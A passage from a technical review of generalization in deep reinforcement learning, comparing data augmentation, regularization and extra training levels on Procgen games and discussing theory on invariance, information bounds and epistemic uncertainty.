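| StarPilot | 200 | 20.3 | 24.5 (cutout, cutout-colour) | +4.2 | −0.1 |
| Jumper | 100 | 5.2 | 6.1 (colour jitter) | +0.9 | +0.3 |
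| Jumper | 200 | 6.0 | 5.9 (colour jitter) | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The best gain falls by about a third on Bigfish, hardly changes on StarPilot and disappears on Jumper. Laskin and colleagues say the result on Jumper is weak because the agent has to cope with new map layouts and probably needs memory, and altering images helps with neither.

On Bigfish and StarPilot, the best augmented agent trained on 100 levels beat the plain agent trained on 200. If the plain agents had kept improving at the same rate per level, they would have needed about 245 levels on Bigfish and 290 on StarPilot to catch up. Improvement usually slows as levels are added, so they may have needed even more. Laskin and colleagues take the result as a sign that augmentation can be better than extra levels for learning representations that generalize, but test return doesn't measure what changed inside the network.

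Many of the alterations lowered the return. With 100 levels, random convolution cut the return on StarPilot from 18.0 to 7.4. With 200 levels, seven of the eight alterations lowered the return on Bigfish, and all eight lowered it on Jumper. On average, the alterations produced no worthwhile gain in any of these games.

### Mixing observations from different levels

In *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020) argue that cropping or recolouring only produces images similar to those the agent already has. Their method, mixreg, instead blends images from different levels.

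For each observation $s_i$ in a batch of experience, the program picks a partner $s_j$ at random from the same batch, draws a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and blends the two images pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde{s} = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda) s_j.$$

It then blends the training signals in the same proportions:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j.$$

Here $y$ can be the target for predicted future reward, or the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than expected. If the first image has a target of 8 and a weight of 0.75, and the second has a target of 2, the network should predict 6.5 for the blend. Actions in these games are discrete choices, so the program keeps the action from the image with the larger weight. PPO then updates the policy on the blended batch. Wang and colleagues draw $\lambda$ from a distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, so about two thirds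 of the blends are at least 90% one image.

Mixreg pushes the network's predictions to change linearly from one observation to another. It doesn't fit neatly under either coverage or invariance, because a blend of two levels doesn't resemble anything in the test set and the method doesn't specify any nuisance factor to ignore. When Wang and colleagues blended the images but not the training signals, some games showed no improvement over plain PPO, so more varied images were not enough by themselves.

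They also compared a million pairs of observations to measure how much the network's internal representation changed relative to the change in the image. The largest ratio was smaller with mixreg, which suggests a smoother function. Smoothness is less selective than invariance to backgrounds, because it makes the agent less sensitive to all small changes, including some that should affect its actions.

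The main comparison used 500 levels in hard mode, six games and 200 million training steps. Mixreg beat plain PPO by a wide margin, and its gains were more consistent than those from a weight penalty or batch normalization, two standard forms of regularization. Cutout-colour, cropping and random convolution all did worse than mixreg, and in some games worse than plain PPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that these alterations add little diversity while making the training images less like the test images.

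Mixreg kept its advantage across different numbers of training levels, and it reached a given test return with fewer levels than plain PPO. It also helped when the network had two or four times as many channels. One exception was Fruitbot, where the final return barely improved, although the agent learned faster.

### Why the augmentation results disagree

The two studies differ in much more than level count, so together they don't show that augmentation helps at 100 or 200 levels and stops helping by 500.

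| | Laskin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 100 and 200 | 500 in the main comparison |
| Difficulty | Easy | Hard |
| Training steps | 20 million | 200 million |
| Steps per level | 200,000 and 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Games | Bigfish, StarPilot, Jumper | Caveflyer, Climber, Dodgeball, Fruitbot, Jumper, StarPilot |
| Weight on random-looking play (entropy bonus) | 0.1 | 0.01 |

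The agents trained on 500 levels spent more time on each level than those trained on 100, so their training was both broader and more repetitive. Only Jumper and StarPilot appear in both studies, and the results for those games don't conflict much. Augmentation helped little on Jumper in Laskin and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues name StarPilot as a game where augmentation or regularization methods other than mixreg beat plain PPO, and where adding mixreg to them helped further.

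The crop results are also in doubt, because Wang and colleagues report that RAD's released code cut a 64-by-64 window out of a 64-by-64 image, which returns the same image. If the Procgen results came from that code, the crop agents were plain PPO agents, and cropping can't explain the jump from 1.9 to 5.4 on Bigfish. Wang and colleagues wrote their own version, which enlarges the image to 75 by 75 before cropping.

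Results that Ma and colleagues collected from other papers suggest that augmentation does help on Bigfish. With 200 training levels and the most suitable augmentation for each game, RAD raised the average return over ten runs from 4.0 to 9.9 on Bigfish, from 24.7 to 33.4 on StarPilot and from 5.8 to 6.5 on Jumper. The Bigfish gain of 5.9 is more than twice the 2.4 that Laskin and colleagues found with the same number of levels, and the difference of 3.5 points is about three times the decline they measured between 100 and 200 levels.

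In the same collection, RAD with 200 levels beats mixreg on ten of the 16 games, loses on three and ties on three, whereas single-image alterations trailed mixreg with 500 levels. These alterations may lose value faster than mixreg as the number of levels grows. But the RAD results use a different alteration for each game, chosen for how well it worked, while Wang and colleagues applied the same three alterations to every game.

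How the altered images are used in training also has a large effect on test return. Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 200 levels that all had the same background, then tested them on unseen levels of six games. Their version of random crop keeps a random rectangle and blanks the rest. When they fed these images straight into PPO, as RAD does, average test return was 0.46 times that of plain PPO. It was 1.52 times that of plain PPO when they used the images only in an added penalty on the agent for responding differently to the original and altered versions, a method called DrAC.

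Ko and Ok's own method did better still, with 1.80 times plain PPO's return. It alternates ordinary PPO updates with phases that train the network to respond to both the original and altered versions of an image as it previously responded to the original. So with the same levels and the same alteration, the return ranged from less than half of plain PPO's to nearly double.

They also tried delaying the augmentation until reinforcement learning had finished, when it could no longer affect which states the agent visited. Test return was then only 1.09 times that of plain PPO. The alternating method had also raised training return by 25%, so much of its benefit probably came from helping the agent learn the games. The comparison is imperfect because the late phase was short and used less varied data than the agent had seen during training.

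### Regularization in CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues tested several kinds of regularization on IMPALA-CNN agents in CoinRun, but only with 500 training levels.

A weight penalty discourages large parameter values, which tends to favour simpler functions. The best strength tested was $10^{-4}$. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and a probability of 0.1 per unit worked best. Both narrowed the generalization gap, but dropout had the smaller effect, even though the dropout agents trained for 512 million steps instead of 256 million because they took longer to converge.

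A form of cutout that covers several parts of each image with coloured rectangles also raised test performance, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals in each layer using their average and spread across the current batch.

Combining cutout, batch normalization and the weight penalty worked only slightly better than the best of them alone. There was probably room for a larger gain, because the plain agent's test score with 500 levels is 18 points below its score with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the methods may address similar causes of poor generalization.

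If they are right, the coloured rectangles in cutout probably don't help mainly by resembling something in the test levels, because a weight penalty fixes largely the same problem without adding any images. But the penalty also contains no information about which features are irrelevant. Both methods may simply make it harder for the network to fit fine details of its training levels, whether in the background, the layout or the timing of an enemy.

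### Random actions as a source of coverage

Cobbe and colleagues found that adding randomness to the agent's behaviour improved generalization more than the weight penalty, dropout, cutout or batch normalization did. In one version, they replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one at a fixed rate. In the other, they increased PPO's entropy bonus, a training term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The two methods gave similar improvements.

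These agents trained for 512 million steps, which may explain part of their lead over methods tested for 256 million. Agents with dropout also trained for 512 million steps but improved less, so training time probably does not explain the entire lead.

One likely reason is that random actions expose the agent to more states without adding levels. A CoinRun agent that has settled on one route through a level sees the same jumps and landings every time. A random action can leave it short of a platform or too close to an enemy, and it then has to learn how to recover. An unseen level is likely to put the agent in such positions too.

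The robot-arm experiment by Weltevrede and colleagues supports this reading, because adding starting poses within the same four levels raised test return even when the poses were chosen at random. In CoinRun, though, random actions also stop the agent from relying on a memorized sequence of moves, and a higher entropy bonus directly keeps the policy from becoming too deterministic. Either effect could reduce overfitting even if the new states didn't help.

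Randomness doesn't always help generalization, either. Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier maze experiments in which random starting positions and randomly repeated actions often failed to prevent memorization. They also had little success combining random actions or a high entropy bonus with other forms of regularization, and could not explain why. If randomness helped only by adding states to training, one might expect it to combine well with a weight penalty.

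The entropy bonus also complicates the comparison between RAD and mixreg. Laskin and colleagues list a bonus for RAD ten times as large as the one Wang and colleagues used for mixreg, so the plain PPO agents in the RAD experiments may already have benefited somewhat from extra exploration.

### A robot study with up to 10,000 scenes

*Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2025) varied both the number of environments and the amount of augmentation, over a much wider range than the Procgen experiments. However, its robots learn by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. A person operates the robot to demonstrate a task, such as putting a pen in a cup, and the policy learns to copy the actions.

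The network trains on the demonstrations and on sets of still images that show the same scene under different conditions. An added loss pulls together the representations of images that show the same state and pushes apart those that show different states. Other losses train the network to predict how the camera has moved and where the important objects are. The researchers then test the robot with new camera positions, lighting and clutter.

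The "environments" in this experiment are static scenes, and the augmentations are additional views of each scene. With ten views per scene, success from new camera positions rose from 27% with 100 scenes to 43% with 10,000. With 10,000 scenes, increasing the views per scene from five to 20 raised success from 38% to 48%.

Extra views therefore still clearly helped with 10,000 scenes, which counts against a general rule that augmentation stops helping once environments are plentiful. The benefit may have shrunk as scenes were added, but checking this would require the same comparison of five and 20 views with only 100 scenes, and Yang and colleagues don't give those figures. Success was also below 50%, which left plenty of room to improve.

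With 10,000 scenes, success rises by about five points each time the number of views doubles. Going from 100 to 10,000 scenes adds 16 points over six to seven doublings, or about 2.4 points per doubling. If that rate is roughly constant, doubling the views raises success about as much as quadrupling the scenes.

The method is designed to teach invariance, but it does so by supplying more examples of the conditions that the test varies. A new view of a scene also adds information about it, which a crop of an existing image does not. Yang and colleagues found that generative image models could produce new views for camera rotations of around 30 degrees but failed at larger ones, where real images of static scenes worked better.

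### Does the benefit shrink?

The decline on Bigfish is the most direct evidence that augmentation helps less as the number of levels grows, but it is not strong. The gain from augmentation fell by 1.1 points between 100 and 200 levels, with a standard error of about 0.6 estimated from the spread between runs, so the decline is less than two standard errors. On StarPilot the gain fell by 0.2 points with a standard error of about 1.6, so the true change could be a large fall or a large rise. Three runs per setting are too few to measure a change in the gain, because its error combines the errors of four averages.

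Choosing the best alteration by its test return biases its reported gain upward. On Jumper with 100 levels, plain PPO's return had a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs. If all eight alterations had no effect and their returns varied that much, the best three-run average would still be about 0.4 points above plain PPO's expected return. The reported gain is 0.9 points, so selection could plausibly account for a good part of it.

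One way to avoid this bias is to compare the same alteration at both level counts. Cropping's gain on Bigfish falls from 3.5 to 2.4, as before, but on StarPilot it rises from 2.3 to 4.0. The average gain over all eight alterations similarly falls on Bigfish and Jumper and rises on StarPilot. The best gain on StarPilot is nearly constant, so it doesn't show this rise.

The size of a decline can also depend on whether gains are measured in points or percentages. The best gain on Bigfish falls from 3.5 to 2.4 points, but from 184% to 56% in percentage terms. The percentage starts so high because plain PPO's return was only 1.9 with 100 levels. On StarPilot, where the baseline was higher, the percentage gain falls only from 24% to 21%.

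Ceilings create shrinkage of another kind. A method that leaves the agent's final skill unchanged can't take test return much above what the agent would reach with unlimited levels. A fairer measure is the share of the missing return that the method recovers:

$$h(n) = \frac{m(n) - p(n)}{p(\infty) - p(n)}.$$

Here $p(n)$ is the plain agent's test return with $n$ levels, $m(n)$ is the return with the method added, and $p(\infty)$ is the plain agent's return with unlimited levels. The table shows the gains from a hypothetical method that always closes half the gap between $p(n)$ and $p(\infty)$ for IMPALA-CNN in CoinRun. The exchange rates are estimated by linear interpolation between the level counts that Cobbe and colleagues tested.

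| Training levels | Plain agent, test | Gain in percentage points | Extra levels for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.6% | 15.9 | about 640 |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 6.7 | about 1,260 |
| 4,000 | 95.9% | 1.2 | about 3,400 |

As the number of levels grows, the gain falls by more than 90%, but the exchange rate rises fivefold because each extra level helps the plain agent less. By the third measure, the share recovered, the method works equally well at every level count. A claim that augmentation matters less with more levels therefore needs to specify the measure.

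A score ceiling is unlikely to explain the decline on Bigfish. In the results that Ma and colleagues collected, the best method scores 19.2 on Bigfish with 200 levels, far above the 6.7 that Laskin and colleagues got with cropping. The corresponding best scores are 40.9 on StarPilot and 8.4 on Jumper, so agents had room to improve in all three games.

A single test return can also average over opposite effects. Ko and Ok found that one colour alteration, applied after training, doubled return on unseen backgrounds but reduced it on unseen levels. If the test's mix of new backgrounds and new layouts changes with the level count or the game, the measured benefit can rise or fall even when the agent's response to each stays the same.

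Few of these experiments directly test how the benefit of augmentation or regularization changes with the number of training levels. Cobbe and colleagues tested regularization only with 500 CoinRun levels, and Ko and Ok trained only on 200 Procgen levels. Wang and colleagues compared mixreg with plain PPO over a range of level counts, but compared it with single-image alterations only at 500 levels. Yang and colleagues covered the widest range, but in imitation learning. For ordinary image augmentation in reinforcement learning, the evidence that gains shrink as levels are added comes mostly from Laskin and colleagues, who tested two level counts in three games, with three runs each.

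## Why invariance and extra data can produce the same curve

More runs at more level counts would show whether the benefit of augmentation shrinks as the number of levels grows, but not why. In some simple problems that theorists can solve, building in an invariance lowers test error exactly as collecting more data does, so the invariance and coverage explanations predict the same curve.

### Invariance as a multiplier on the data

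The cleanest results concern kernel ridge regression, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training input. A function called the kernel measures similarity, and a penalty discourages complicated solutions. Suppose rotating an input image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees doesn't change the right answer. These three rotations, together with leaving the image unchanged, form a group of four transformations. A kernel builds in the invariance if it treats all four versions of an image as the same input.

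Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, worked out how much this helps. For a finite group $G$ with $|G|$ transformations, the expected error beyond what noise makes unavoidable is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{vol}(M)}{n\,|G|}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training samples, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the answers, $\mathrm{vol}(M)$ and $d$ are the volume and dimension of the space of inputs, and $s$ measures how smooth the target function is. An ordinary kernel has the same formula with $|G| = 1$. The sample size and the group size appear only as a product, so an invariance to four turns has the same effect in the formula as four times as much data. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no other method can improve on this worst-case rate by more than a constant factor.

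The table gives example errors, in thousandths, for $s = d$, which makes the exponent 2/3. Both $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{vol}(M)$ and the constant of proportionality are set to 1.

| Samples | Error, ordinary kernel | Error, invariant kernel | Gain from invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 3.97 | 6.03 |
| 4,000 | 3.97 | 1.57 | 2.39 |
| 16,000 | 1.57 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The invariant kernel's error in each row equals the ordinary kernel's error in the next. The gain falls by 60% from one row to the next, although the invariant kernel is exactly as invariant with 16,000 samples as with 1,000. The invariance is still worth three extra samples for every real one, so the falling gain in the last column does not mean that it is becoming redundant.

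Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, explain why gains from invariance and from extra data look alike. When the target is invariant, the ordinary kernel can approximate it just as well as the invariant kernel can. The invariant kernel's only advantage is that it restricts the fit to a smaller set of functions, which reduces the error caused by noisy data. Extra samples reduce the same part of the error.

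They also show that the full multiplier appears only with large samples. Suppose an input has ten coordinates and the answer doesn't change when the first two swap places, which gives a group of size two. Nine of the ten independent linear functions of the input can be chosen to respect the swap, so knowing about it rules out only a tenth of the possibilities. For very complicated functions, the share ruled out approaches a half. With little data, the method can fit only simple functions, and at the linear stage the invariance is equivalent, under the guarantee, to about 11% more data. As the sample grows, the gain approaches that of doubling the data.

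These results assume that the samples are independent, the target is smooth and exactly invariant, and the learner receives a (noisy) correct answer for each input. Reinforcement learning violates several of these assumptions because the agent's actions determine which states it sees, successive states are closely related, and nobody supplies the correct action. The multiplier of $|G|$ also applies only to finite groups. For a continuous change, such as rotation by any angle, the invariance can reduce the effective dimension $d$, in which case the number of samples needed to match its benefit grows faster than the sample size.

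The intuition applies to games better than the formula does. If $n$ levels are split evenly among 20 themes, an agent that learns each theme separately has about $n/20$ levels for each, while an agent that ignores theme can learn from all $n$.

Low test error also guarantees a limited kind of invariance. Suppose a learned function has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ against an invariant target. If every rotated image is as common as the original, the function has the same error on the rotated images. The target gives the same output for an image and its rotated version, so the function's outputs for the two differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ in root mean square. In the example, this bound for the ordinary kernel falls from 0.20 with 1,000 samples to 0.08 with 16,000.

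An accurate learner is therefore nearly invariant over the range of values in the test, however it became accurate. It may not be invariant outside that range, which is where a lookup agent and a theme-blind agent differ.

### What the information bound measures

Another line of theory links the generalization gap to how much a learner has absorbed about its particular training data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved a general bound for supervised learning, and Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to game levels. In the form that Garcin and colleagues use,

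$$\text{Gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2 I}{|L|}},$$

where $|L|$ is the number of training levels and returns lie in a range of width $D$. $I$ is a mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The units are nats, so picking one of $k$ equally likely options conveys $\ln k$ nats.

Halving $I$ tightens the bound as much as doubling $|L|$. Invariance can lower $I$, because a policy that ignores backgrounds carries no information about the backgrounds in its training levels, and added coverage can raise $|L|$. The bound is only an upper limit on the gap, so tightening it need not shrink the gap. Garcin and colleagues point out that destroying all the information in the training data would bring both $I$ and the gap to zero and leave the agent playing equally badly everywhere.

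In the original theorem, $I$ is the information that the learned policy carries about the whole set of training levels, meaning how much someone could work out from the finished policy about which levels the experimenter had drawn. Garcin and colleagues instead define $I$ as information about level identity, meaning how well the policy's actions reveal which training level the agent is currently in. That quantity can't exceed $\ln|L|$. With $D = 1$, the bound would then be at most 0.23 for 200 levels and 0.04 for 10,000, even if the policy's actions always revealed the level.

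Those ceilings can't be right. An agent that memorized the winning moves for 10,000 mazes and lost in every other maze would exceed them, with a gap of 1. Real agents exceed them too. With 1,000 CoinRun levels, the ceiling would be about 12 percentage points, but Cobbe and colleagues measured gaps of 12.9 points for IMPALA-CNN and 23.2 for Nature-CNN. The theorem therefore doesn't cover level-identity information, though that quantity may still be a useful measurement.

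A valid example must limit how much information the policy can contain about the whole training set. Suppose an experimenter fixes 1,000 candidate policies in advance, draws 200 levels, and keeps the candidate that scores best on them. The choice contains at most $\ln 1000 = 6.9$ nats of information about the levels, so with $D = 1$ the average gap is at most 0.26. Doubling the levels to 400 lowers the bound to 0.19. Keeping 200 levels but cutting the candidates to 32 halves the maximum information and gives the same bound.

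Training a neural network could store far more information in its parameters than is needed to pick one of 1,000 candidates. With 200 levels and $D = 1$, the bound limits the gap only if $I$ is below 100 nats. I know of no estimate of $I$ for a trained Procgen agent, so the bound is more useful for showing how $I$ and $|L|$ trade off than for predicting a gap.

Bertran and colleagues also state the result slightly incorrectly. They bound the average absolute gap, but the theorem they cite bounds the average gap, in which positive and negative gaps can cancel. A policy fixed in advance has $I = 0$, so their bound is zero, yet by chance the policy will still score slightly better or worse on 200 levels than on the full distribution. Xu and Raginsky's bound on the average absolute gap adds $\ln 2$ to $I$, which covers this case.

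*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes generalization bounds that use information about single samples. One version pairs each training sample with a fresh one and measures how well the learned function can be used to identify which of the two was in the training set. For games, this would measure how well a policy can be used to identify whether a given level was in its training set, which is different from whether the policy can tell its training levels apart.

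### Overfitting with nothing to ignore

Bertran and colleagues identify two ways for an agent to recognise a level. It can use the level's appearance, such as the background theme, or what happens in the level. For example, one level might be the only one with two enemies before the first platform. Invariance to backgrounds removes the first way of recognising a level but not the second.

An agent can memorize its training levels even in a game that always looks the same. In one example, the agent repeatedly chooses among several levers, one of which gives a reward more often than the others. Each training level fixes in advance the rewards for every sequence of choices, so an agent that plays the level again can remember which choices were rewarded.

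Suppose there are ten levers. The best gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the others does so with probability 0.4. In a single training level, the probability that at least one lever gives a reward at any given step is 0.996. An agent that memorizes a winning lever for each step averages 0.996 per step in training but only about 0.43 in a new level, while an agent that always pulls the best lever averages 0.6 in both. The memorizing agent overfits badly even though its observations contain no nuisance factor, so it would benefit from more training levels but not from invariance to appearance.

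Bertran and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents on 500 levels and measured, for each level, how far an agent's overall mix of actions was from that of an agent trained on unlimited levels. A weight penalty cut this distance on test levels from 0.57 to 0.19, but test return rose only from 7.47 to 7.49 out of 10. A policy can therefore change a great deal while its return barely changes.

Their own method did better. It divides the training levels among ten policies that share one internal representation, and it collects data by following the average of the ten. This discourages moves that work only in particular levels, such as a running jump that is safe only if the agent remembers that the landing point is clear. With no extra levels, test return rose to 8.23, compared with 9.05 for the unlimited-level agent, and the distance fell to 0.10. The improvement isn't clear evidence of less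 memorization, because following an average policy also changes which states the agent visits.

### Evidence from supervised learning

Supervised learning allows cleaner comparisons, because the researcher fixes the data and can build a network that is exactly invariant. Geiping and colleagues did this for left-right flips of images. They made classifiers flip-invariant by averaging predictions over both versions of an image, by first converting each image to a standard orientation, or by constraining the network's filters. They compared these classifiers with an ordinary network trained on randomly flipped images, using training sets of different sizes.

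On small and medium training sets, the exactly invariant networks did worse than the networks trained on flipped images, but they caught up as the training set grew. If flipping helped only by teaching the invariance, the invariant networks should have done at least as well at every size. Augmentation must therefore have added something besides invariance that mattered most when data was scarce.

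Geiping and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the randomness that augmentation adds to training. They measured how far they could move a trained network's parameters in random directions before its loss on plain images reached a fixed value. They could move the parameters farther in networks trained with strong augmentation, which is a sign of a flatter solution, and flatter solutions usually generalize better. With enough data, training with and without augmentation produced about equally flat solutions. A benefit from flatness would therefore shrink as the data grew, as would benefits from invariance or coverage.

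In another experiment, they took one image from each of ten classes, made a dataset of rotated copies, and tested whether a classifier could recognise each image at new angles. They augmented the training data with flips and crops. These can't produce a rotated copy, so they neither taught the relevant invariance nor supplied examples like those in the test. Both still improved accuracy, and random crops improved it greatly.

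How often a learner repeats its data matters too. In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict how rigid objects move and collide. Rotating the whole scene should rotate the predicted motion with it, a property called equivariance. Invariance is the special case in which the output doesn't change. The researchers compared an equivariant transformer with a standard one, trained with and without randomly transformed scenes. With a fixed computing budget, they varied the amount of distinct data from 2 million to 200 billion tokens, where each token describes one face of an object's surface.

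With little distinct data, the equivariant network performed far better than the plain one, but augmentation closed the gap when the networks made thousands of passes through the data. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference, presumably because the scenes were already varied enough. Game agents trained on a few hundred levels are closer to the case with repeated data, since they return to each level thousands of times.

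However, the equivariant network kept its advantage even with unlimited data. Its error was about half that of the standard network at each computing budget that Brehmer and colleagues tested. Built-in symmetry can evidently make learning more efficient as well as reduce the data needed. Whether a benefit persists with unlimited levels therefore doesn't establish whether it comes from invariance.

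Augmentation doesn't always replace built-in symmetry. In *Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images*, Gerken, Carlsson and colleagues (2022) projected handwritten digits onto a sphere and rotated them. Large non-equivariant networks trained with enough augmentation matched an equivariant network at naming the digit. They still performed worse, even with heavy augmentation, when they had to label every pixel, a task where the answer must rotate with the image. Ignoring a game's background resembles naming the digit, while flipping the screen is closer to labeling the pixels.

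The most useful comparison comes from a fluid dynamics study that measures error and symmetry separately. Simulations of turbulent flow often use a coarse grid and must estimate the effect of eddies too small for it. If the flow is rotated by any of the 24 rotations that map a cube onto itself, the correct estimate rotates with it. In *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures*, McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to make this estimate, with and without rotated copies of the data, and measured how much each network's predictions departed from this rule.

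With the full training set of 900 boxes of fluid, the network trained without rotated copies nearly matched the validation loss of the one trained with them. But it still followed the rotation rule less closely, as it had at every smaller training size. The similar losses were therefore not enough to show that the network had learned from ordinary data everything it could have learned from augmentation.

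However, the model had learned some of the symmetry from ordinary data. Its departures from the symmetry decreased as the training set grew, and they were smaller for flow from the centre of the channel, where turbulence looks more alike in every direction. This supports the idea that diversity can produce invariance.

In a second comparison, where the networks received data from only one point in the flow at a time, the network trained without rotated copies had the lower loss but satisfied the rotation rule less well. McConkey and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences may be noise. Even so, their results are a direct reason not to use a loss curve to judge how much symmetry a network has learned.

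### Two agents with the same curve

Two agents can produce exactly the same curve. Consider a version of the toy game in which some themes are more common than others. The first theme takes a random share of all levels, with every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. The second takes a share of the remainder in the same way, and so on without end. Averaged over games made this way, the probability that a new level shows a theme absent from the first $n$ levels is exactly $1/(n+1)$, so the lookup agent's expected test return is $n/(n+1)$.

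Suppose another agent gradually learns to ignore themes and wins a share $n/(n+1)$ of unseen levels, whatever their theme. Reliance on the common view grew at the same rate in the earlier linear example. Both agents win every training level.

| Training levels | Test return, either agent | Gain from full theme-blindness | Lookup agent, theme outside the game | Gradual agent, theme outside the game |
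|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 points | 0% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 10 points | 0% | 90% |
| 99 | 99% | 1 point | 0% | 99% |

The two agents have the same training return, test return and generalization gap at every level count. A method that made either one fully theme-blind would bring the same gain, and as levels were added, that gain would shrink at the same rate for both. It would shrink for the gradual agent because the added levels make it more invariant to theme, and for the lookup agent because they fill in more of its list of themes.

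The shape of the curve doesn't help distinguish invariance from extra data either, because an experimenter who doesn't know how often each nuisance value appears can't tell which shape to expect from a lookup agent. In the original toy game, with 20 equally common themes, the lookup agent's gap shrank exponentially. Here it shrinks much more slowly, although only the frequencies of the themes have changed.

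The same problem arises for methods that only partly close the gap. Suppose a plain agent's test return is $p_\infty - a n^{-c}$, where $p_\infty$ is its return with unlimited levels and $a$ and $c$ are positive constants. If a method has the effect of multiplying the number of levels by $k$, it gains

$$a n^{-c}\left(1 - k^{-c}\right).$$

The multiplier might come from an invariance that lets the agent pool experience from $k$ themes, or from an augmentation that repaints each level in $k$ useful ways. In both cases, the gain shrinks as $n$ grows, while the share of missing return recovered stays at $1 - k^{-c}$. If an experiment found that this share also fell as $n$ grew, the extra levels might already have taught the agent the invariance or covered the repainted versions.

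Even if many more runs confirmed that RAD's benefit on Bigfish declines, or showed a similar decline for mixreg, the result would not favour either explanation.

### Uncertainty that invariance doesn't remove

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that neither better representations nor ordinary reward maximization on the training levels fully solves generalization. After training on a limited number of levels, the agent has seen only enough to narrow the possibilities to many different environments, so in a new level it can't be sure which one it is in, even if the screen shows the full state.

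Their example is a robot that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a map or look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would succeed 15 percentage points more often. Making the robot ignore the colour of the paper might improve its map reading, but if its accuracy on new maps stayed below 95%, training would still favour the map even though the windows would work better.

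Ghosh and colleagues formalize this with what they call an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). Each episode takes place in one environment drawn from all those consistent with the training data, in proportion to its probability, and the agent doesn't know which. They prove that a policy's average return in this process equals its expected test return if the initial beliefs about possible environments are correct. The best policy may therefore need to gather information, remember failed attempts or act at random, even when none of this would help if the agent fully knew the environment.

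One test of the idea used a game in which the agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its category until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm, DQN, learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when that answer was wrong on a new picture, the agent repeated it. Two other agents were modified to change their answer after a first mistake. One guessed at random, and the other tried the remaining categories in order of confidence. Both did better than DQN on new pictures, although all three performed equally well in training.

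Repeating a wrong guess can lose many points. Suppose the first guess is right for 80% of new pictures, there are ten categories, and an episode ends after 20 guesses. The agent that repeats itself loses an average of 4 points per picture, while the agent that eliminates categories loses an average of at most 1.8. Both recognise the clothing equally well, so the difference comes from what they do after a mistake.

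Something similar may explain why Keshari's Miner agents did much better when they sampled their actions. An agent that samples can escape a situation where its most probable action doesn't work. Ghosh and colleagues suggest a related reason why training with noise often helps: noise hides part of the environment from the agent, which may encourage behaviour that still works under uncertainty.

This kind of benefit also shrinks with more levels, because fewer environments remain consistent with the data. In the zoo example, looking through the windows stops being the better strategy once the robot can read more than 95% of new maps.

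The objection is strongest for features that affect the best action, such as the layout of a maze. If an agent already ignores the background, an unfamiliar background does no harm. But a few training levels may not be enough to show that the background is irrelevant. If every training level with a forest background happened to have its exit on the right, the agent's experience would fit both a rule that uses the background and one that ignores it.

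## Measuring invariance inside trained agents

An experimenter can test whether an agent relies on a forest background by replacing the forest and seeing whether the agent's actions change, which can't be determined from test return alone. The experimenter can also examine the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that a layer computes from each image. Both approaches measure invariance more directly than a learning curve does. But the results are hard to interpret because agents that measure as more invariant usually differ in other ways too, including how well they play their training levels.

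### Changing only the background

In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) took observations from training levels of all 16 Procgen games and replaced each background with artwork from other Procgen games. Nothing the agent could interact with had changed, so a fully invariant agent would have given every action the same probability as before.

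They compared the action probabilities before and after the change, $P$ and $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

Here $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{M(a)}$. The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ match. With natural logarithms, it reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the two policies share no actions.

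The average divergence was 0.25 for plain PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for the method that Raileanu and colleagues introduced. If an agent chooses between two actions and the new background reverses its preference from 84% and 16% to 16% and 84%, the divergence is 0.25 in natural-log units. A reversal from 78% and 22% gives about 0.16. Even the best of the three agents was therefore far from invariant, at least on some observations.

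The same example shows how the divergence can fall without any gain in invariance. The second agent reverses its preference just as the first does, but its divergence is lower because its preference is weaker. An agent that acted at random would have a divergence of zero.

The new method builds on DrAC (data-regularized actor-critic), the penalty-based alternative to RAD that Ko and Ok tested. PPO's main objective compares the current probability of an action with its probability when the agent collected the data, and RAD's altered images change the quantity that this comparison is meant to estimate. DrAC leaves the comparison alone and adds two penalties:

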